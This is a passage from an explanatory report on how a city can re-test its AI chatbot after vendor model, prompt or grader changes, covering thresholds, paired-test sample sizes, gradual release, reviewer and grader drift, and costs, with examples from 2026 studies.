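Abraham and Bucknall offer the thresholds for their numerical triggers only as illustrations. They accept that deciding which behaviour matters and how much change is too much requires a value judgement. Existing laws also set arbitrary thresholds, such as 365 days for a hiring tool or a third of the original computing power for a model. An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if everyone knows where it is, but a badly placed one causes false alarms or misses real problems.

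Sampling error limits how low the threshold for repeating an evaluation can be set. Suppose the city must repeat its full evaluation whenever accuracy falls by more than one percentage point, and it uses 1,000 fresh questions for each check. If the chatbot hasn't changed and is right 90 per cent of the time, chance alone would trigger a full evaluation in more than one check in five. A three-point threshold would reduce false alarms to about 1 per cent, but would miss a real fall of two points more than three times in four.

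Using the same questions each time makes the comparison more precise but the test easier to game. Companies may improve their results on the known questions while the system gets worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. A sensible compromise is to keep some questions fixed for comparison and add new ones that nobody could have prepared for.

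A company can also satisfy a fixed measure without intending to. Facchini cites a study by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but were no more likely to pick them as winners. Auditors who counted only last places would have found an improvement, and auditors who measured only amounts would have misjudged DeepSeek's new model in the same way. Auditors can combine several measures, though no set of measures covers everything.

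Neither proposal includes a cost estimate. The city would pay its staff about $3,000 to mark one yearly test of 1,000 answers. Repeating the test after each of the four changes that affected the chatbot's answers would cost $12,000. If only changes to the vendor's model required a retest, retesting would probably cost $3,000 to $6,000 a year, because outside monitoring suggests that a typical hosted model changes once or twice a year.

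Disclosing and re-testing changes is easier to justify for some systems than for others. A missed change in a sepsis alarm can kill someone, while one in a chatbot that finds library opening hours is a nuisance. Abraham and Bucknall point to aviation, medicines and medical devices as industries that already disclose and re-test changes. Those industries show that such rules are workable, but their products are mostly riskier than a typical chatbot and change less often.

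Abraham and Bucknall's graded duties reduce the expense, since a new filter would need only a log entry unless it also significantly changed the model's refusals. The vendor would write that entry once for all its customers. Without the entry, each customer has to find the change on its own, and a small city may not have anyone who could.

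## How to re-test a system after each change

When a part of the city's chatbot changes, someone has to find out whether residents now get worse answers. Engineers and statisticians published several methods for this in 2026. Together they suggest six steps:

1. During the pilot, record the full configuration: the exact model identifier, the system prompt, the documents and their index, the embedding model, the filters, the tools and every setting. Store the pilot's questions, answers and marks with it.
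2. Keep a regression set, and collect fresh questions before each test.
3. Write down the limits that the new version must meet before anyone sees its answers.
4. Give the old and new versions the same questions in the same week, changing one part at a time.
5. Release the new version to a few users first.
6. Keep the old version ready, so that the city can switch back.

### Questions and limits

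Badagi and colleagues recommend including three kinds of cases in a regression set: unusual questions at the edge of what the system handles, unsafe or hostile questions, and questions the system got wrong until someone edited the prompt. A new model may interpret the edited prompt differently, so the cases fixed by the edit are the first to check after an update. They also recommend adding a case after every failure in live use.

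Abbas and colleagues would test every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one, which also makes it harder to tune the system to known questions. ExecutiveGov explains a related distinction from a NIST publication on statistical models for AI evaluation: accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The city could draw 200 recent questions from its logs before each test and add them to the regression set afterwards.

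Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a way to set the limits. The buyer writes a "production contract", an internal list of rules with measurable thresholds, and groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" then holds back any update that misses the limit in any group, even if its average score is high. In their example of a company that uses AI to write software, more than 95 per cent of the database code must pass its tests, all structured data must follow the right format, and no code may break the security rules.

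Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login code, data checks and structured output, and ran each one three to five times on Claude's website. Login and database functions stayed stable across models, but structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python for one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data that another program might not expect.

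Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they think suggests an unannounced change at Anthropic. Chance could easily explain it, since a model that gets a task wrong one time in ten will still pass five runs in a row 59 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that some prompts passed in one run and failed in another, that they set their thresholds by intuition, and that the website doesn't show exact versions. The trial shows that the method can find failures worth investigating, but not how often it would stop a harmful update or block a good one.

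Some thresholds need resetting whenever the model changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a system with a target miss rate of 10 per cent. When the researchers replaced its model with a smaller one, the miss rate rose to 16.4 per cent if they set the threshold using the old model's scores, but stayed at 9.9 per cent if they used fresh cases. A chatbot that passes a question to a benefits officer whenever its confidence is low would also need its threshold reset on fresh cases after a model change.

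### Gradual release and a way back

For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a shadow run, in which the new version processes real requests but nobody acts on its output. Residents would keep getting the old version's answers while officers compared them with the new version's. A limited release could follow, with rules set beforehand for when to stop it.

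Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users, starts each new version of its customer-service agents on 1 to 5 per cent of traffic while staff watch satisfaction, errors and transfers to human agents (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, 2026). The bank also runs its full set of tests before any change of model. When it tried replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the new model answered customers without first looking up their data, until the bank added an instruction to the prompt to do so. GPT-5 then failed less often than GPT-4.1 in every test category except conciseness, and also did better with real customers.

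Among the versions Nubank released, those with fewer failures in pre-release tests tended to get higher customer ratings. This is good evidence that pre-release tests can predict results after release, though most of the versions differed because Nubank had added features, not because the vendor had made changes.

A small release is less informative for a small organisation. If the city's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, 5 per cent of traffic is about 115 questions a week. A jump in refusals from 5 to 20 per cent would be detectable within a week, but a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent would take about six weeks to detect. With only 1 per cent of traffic, detecting the same fall in accuracy would take about seven months. The city should therefore rely mainly on the side-by-side test and use the gradual release to catch obvious failures.

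A team can go back to an old prompt or index if it saved a copy, but it can go back to an old model only while the vendor still offers it, which a contract may guarantee for a few weeks. After that, the fallback has to be another model that has passed the same tests, or a web page with links and a phone number.

Nubank numbers the versions of each part of its prompt separately, and Gupta and colleagues believe a fix to one step doesn't require re-testing the whole prompt. Badagi and colleagues would re-test the edited prompt and any later prompts that depend on it. Their more cautious approach seems right, since Anthropic blamed a drop in Claude Code's scores on a new line combined with other prompt changes.

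### How many questions a test needs

A test can raise a false alarm about a harmless update or miss a harmful one. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size (the power). Suppose the city wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number needed for each version is

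$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2}\approx 680$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The values 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power.

The city needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because only the questions on which they differ help to show which is better. If a share $b$ of all answers goes from right to wrong and a share $c$ goes from wrong to right, the formula becomes

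$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,[b+c-(b-c)^2]}{(b-c)^2}$$

With $b$ at 8 per cent and $c$ at 3 per cent, accuracy again falls by five points, but the city needs only about 340 questions. The saving depends on how many answers change:

| Fall to detect | Same questions for both? | Newly wrong | Newly right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | No | – | – | 680 per version |
| 90% to 85% | Yes | 8% | 3% | 340 |
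| 90% to 85% | Yes | 10% | 5% | 460 |
| 90% to 88% | Yes | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2,150 |

The last row shows that the city's 1,000 questions are too few to detect a two-point fall reliably. If 11 per cent of answers change, the test can reliably detect a fall of about three points.

Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that testing both systems on the same questions cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. The paper also warns that several popular calculators assume each system gets different questions, and that a common way of adjusting their results gives about half the right number. In one example, it gives 515 questions when the test needs 1,028.

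These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If ten questions depend on the same leaflet, one bad passage could make all ten answers wrong, so the city would need more questions, preferably spread over many leaflets. Asking each question several times reduces the effect of randomness in the answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which this cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent.

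Once the answers are marked, the city can use a simple test from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong. Suppose that 27 of the city's 340 answers become wrong and 10 become right. If the versions were equally good, each of the 37 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 27 would go against the new version only about four times in 1,000. The city therefore has good reason to think the new version is worse.

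On large public benchmarks, this method detected falls as small as 0.3 per cent. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, also cut one benchmark almost in half by dropping questions on which the versions were unlikely to differ. Doing the same would save the city some marking, but the remaining questions would no longer measure the chatbot's overall accuracy.

A very small test can detect only large changes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that a paired test needs at least six changed answers, all in the same direction, to reach significance. That is a difference of 10 percentage points with 60 tasks, and it would be 24 points with 25 prompts, as in the trial of Claude models.

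The city shouldn't accept an update just because the test found no significant difference. Suppose 20 of 340 answers change from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right. Measured accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 2.6. A better rule is to accept the update only if the interval excludes any fall larger than the city could tolerate.

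Serious errors are harder still, because a good system makes so few of them. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 random cases is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

If a system makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 1 per cent, or almost 100 in a month with 10,000 questions. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. Rejecting any update that shows a security failure in testing is sensible, but passing the test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

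### False alarms from regular tests

If the city runs an independent test every week at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 0.93$$

Re-testing would produce two or three false alarms a year on average, even if nothing changed. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

The city could lower the significance level to 0.05/52, or about 0.1 per cent, which would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent. But detecting the five-point fall would then take about 740 questions a week instead of 340. The city could use fewer questions by repeating the test with new ones after each alarm and acting only if both tests fail. That cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12 per cent, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real fall in any one week from 80 to 64 per cent.

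*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, online change-point detection, which monitors a stream of results for changes and balances false alarms against delay in detection. Evaluators have to fix the rule for raising an alarm in advance. In a simulation in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, when the researchers set a monitor's allowance after seeing the outcome, it raised three times as many false alarms as intended.

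### Pinning a snapshot or following updates

A buyer can pin a system by naming a model snapshot in its code instead of an alias, which gives the buyer time to test a new model before residents use it. During testing, the buyer goes without the new model's fixes and average improvements. Vendors also retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to Badagi and colleagues, so a buyer with a pinned system must still change models every year or so.

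For a system that gives advice about benefits, the best arrangement is probably to pin the live version, test each new model when it comes out, and switch well before the old one is retired. An alias may suit a chatbot that finds library opening hours, or an organisation with nobody to manage the switch, as long as someone checks a sample of live answers.

### Changes in a live service between releases

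Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Zara called its models by fixed version names. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist of nine areas such as delays, freezes and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito combined the nine scores into an index and also counted critical failures, such as lost data or sound badly out of sync with the picture.

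On 23 April, the vendor launched a new model, but Zara kept using the old model's name. The index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations around that date, compared with 0.20 around the company's own release on 12 April. Pinning should keep the change small like this, but the evidence is weak. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 0.12 to a rise of about 0.16, and the authors warn that such intervals are too narrow. Critical failures rose by 4 percentage points around the launch, though that comparison overlaps with the company's own release. Two later launches were too close to another release to test separately.

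The largest shift in the index, an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last in-house release. Nothing in the company's release log explains it. The April release may have taken time to show its full effect, someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the vendor may have altered the model without changing its name, or the applicants may have changed. A buyer that tests only after its own releases would miss a shift like this.

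The April release also shows why one score isn't enough. The index rose, but critical failures increased by 4.7 percentage points. Checklists can also miss problems. In a pre-release version of Zara, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while most checklist scores barely changed, so a marking form should include an overall judgement.

The authors use these movements to estimate how quickly a test result goes out of date. Their uncertainty about the index grows each week by a variance $q$, starting from the uncertainty $P$ left after a test. It reaches the size of a change $D$ that matters after

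$$s=\frac{D^2-P}{q}$$

weeks. For a change as large as the April release, this comes to about five weeks, but the 95 per cent interval runs from one week to 21. The index also moved in a few jumps, whereas the formula assumes a steady drift. Five weeks is therefore a rough figure for this one service, not a schedule for others.

Zhang and Esposito also give an approximate rule for the best interval between tests:

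$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a test and $\kappa$ measures how much the organisation loses by acting on uncertain information. If a test costs four times as much, the best interval between tests doubles. This interval could not be calculated for micro1 because the cost of its failures was unknown.

### When the people or programs marking the answers change

The raw scores for Zara barely rose between March and August, although the agent was apparently getting better. A second reviewer had joined on 21 May and marked interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. In the 10 August batch, the second reviewer marked 43 per cent of the interviews, which lowered the average by

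$$0.43\times 0.79\approx 0.34$$

That offset most of the improvement in the raw average, which rose by only 0.13 standard deviations from 9 May to 10 August, while the corrected average rose by 0.48.

This correction was possible because both reviewers marked interviews from the same fortnight, so a consistent gap between their scores reflected the reviewers and not the agent. The correction estimates that gap and removes it before the batches are compared. It works only if neither reviewer gets harder interviews and the gap stays about the same. The gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 and was smallest in the 1 June batch, so the correction may slightly exaggerate the jump at that date. The first reviewer marked every batch, and those scores alone also show an improvement.

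The second reviewer was much stricter about delays but flagged fewer critical failures, so no single correction would work for every kind of mark. Both reviewers might also have become stricter or more lenient together, which the overlap can't show. The city could check for this by mixing some of the pilot's answers into each new batch, without telling the officers which they are, and comparing the new marks on those answers with the old ones.

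Many organisations use a language model as a grader, which is cheaper than human marking but can also drift. Its vendor may update it, or its agreement with human markers may fall because users ask different questions, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". To detect an updated grader, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set of fixed answers with permanent human marks. If the grader's scores for those answers change, the grader has changed. But fixed answers can't show how well it grades answers to new kinds of questions, so people also need to mark fresh cases. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people mark about 300 cases a week. During its large live trial, the grader stayed within the range of human disagreement.

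Even a stable grader makes mistakes. In Nubank's tests, graders with automatically improved prompts agreed with specialists on 73 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the task. One grader with a hand-written prompt did worse than always guessing the most common mark. Suppose a grader is wrong 18 per cent of the time, equally often on right and wrong answers. A real fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent would then look like a fall from 75.6 to 72.4 per cent, so the city would need more questions to detect it.

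### Costs and help for small buyers

Marking is the main cost. Reviewing Zara's interviews cost micro1 $7,806 a month, or roughly $13 a recording, not counting engineers' time. If the city's officers take three minutes an answer and cost $60 an hour, as assumed earlier, marking 340 new answers would take 17 hours and cost about $1,020. Having them mark the old version's answers again, to rule out a change in their standards, would double that. For cents a year, the city could run an hourly one-token probe like the one Chauvin and colleagues tested, and use the results to decide when marking is worth paying for.

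A small city may not have 17 spare hours or anyone who can do the statistics. A new NIST testing programme could eventually help. According to NIST's *FAQs*, an organisation can supply its own data and task, and NIST will measure how leading models perform on them. Testing was due to begin in summer 2026 with tasks in quantum physics, genomics and video. The programme is open to anyone who accepts its rules, but its first phase will include only a very limited number of outside tests and models (NIST, 2026). Because the programme evaluates models, it wouldn't necessarily test a city's own prompt, documents and filters.

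Cities that use the same model could share some of the work in the meantime. If ten of them commissioned one $3,000 test of a new model on common questions about national benefits, each would pay $300. Each city would still have to test its own prompt and local leaflets, but with a much shorter list of questions. The vendor could also run the common test. It would have an interest in the result, though, so the cities should write the questions and mark at least some of the answers themselves.
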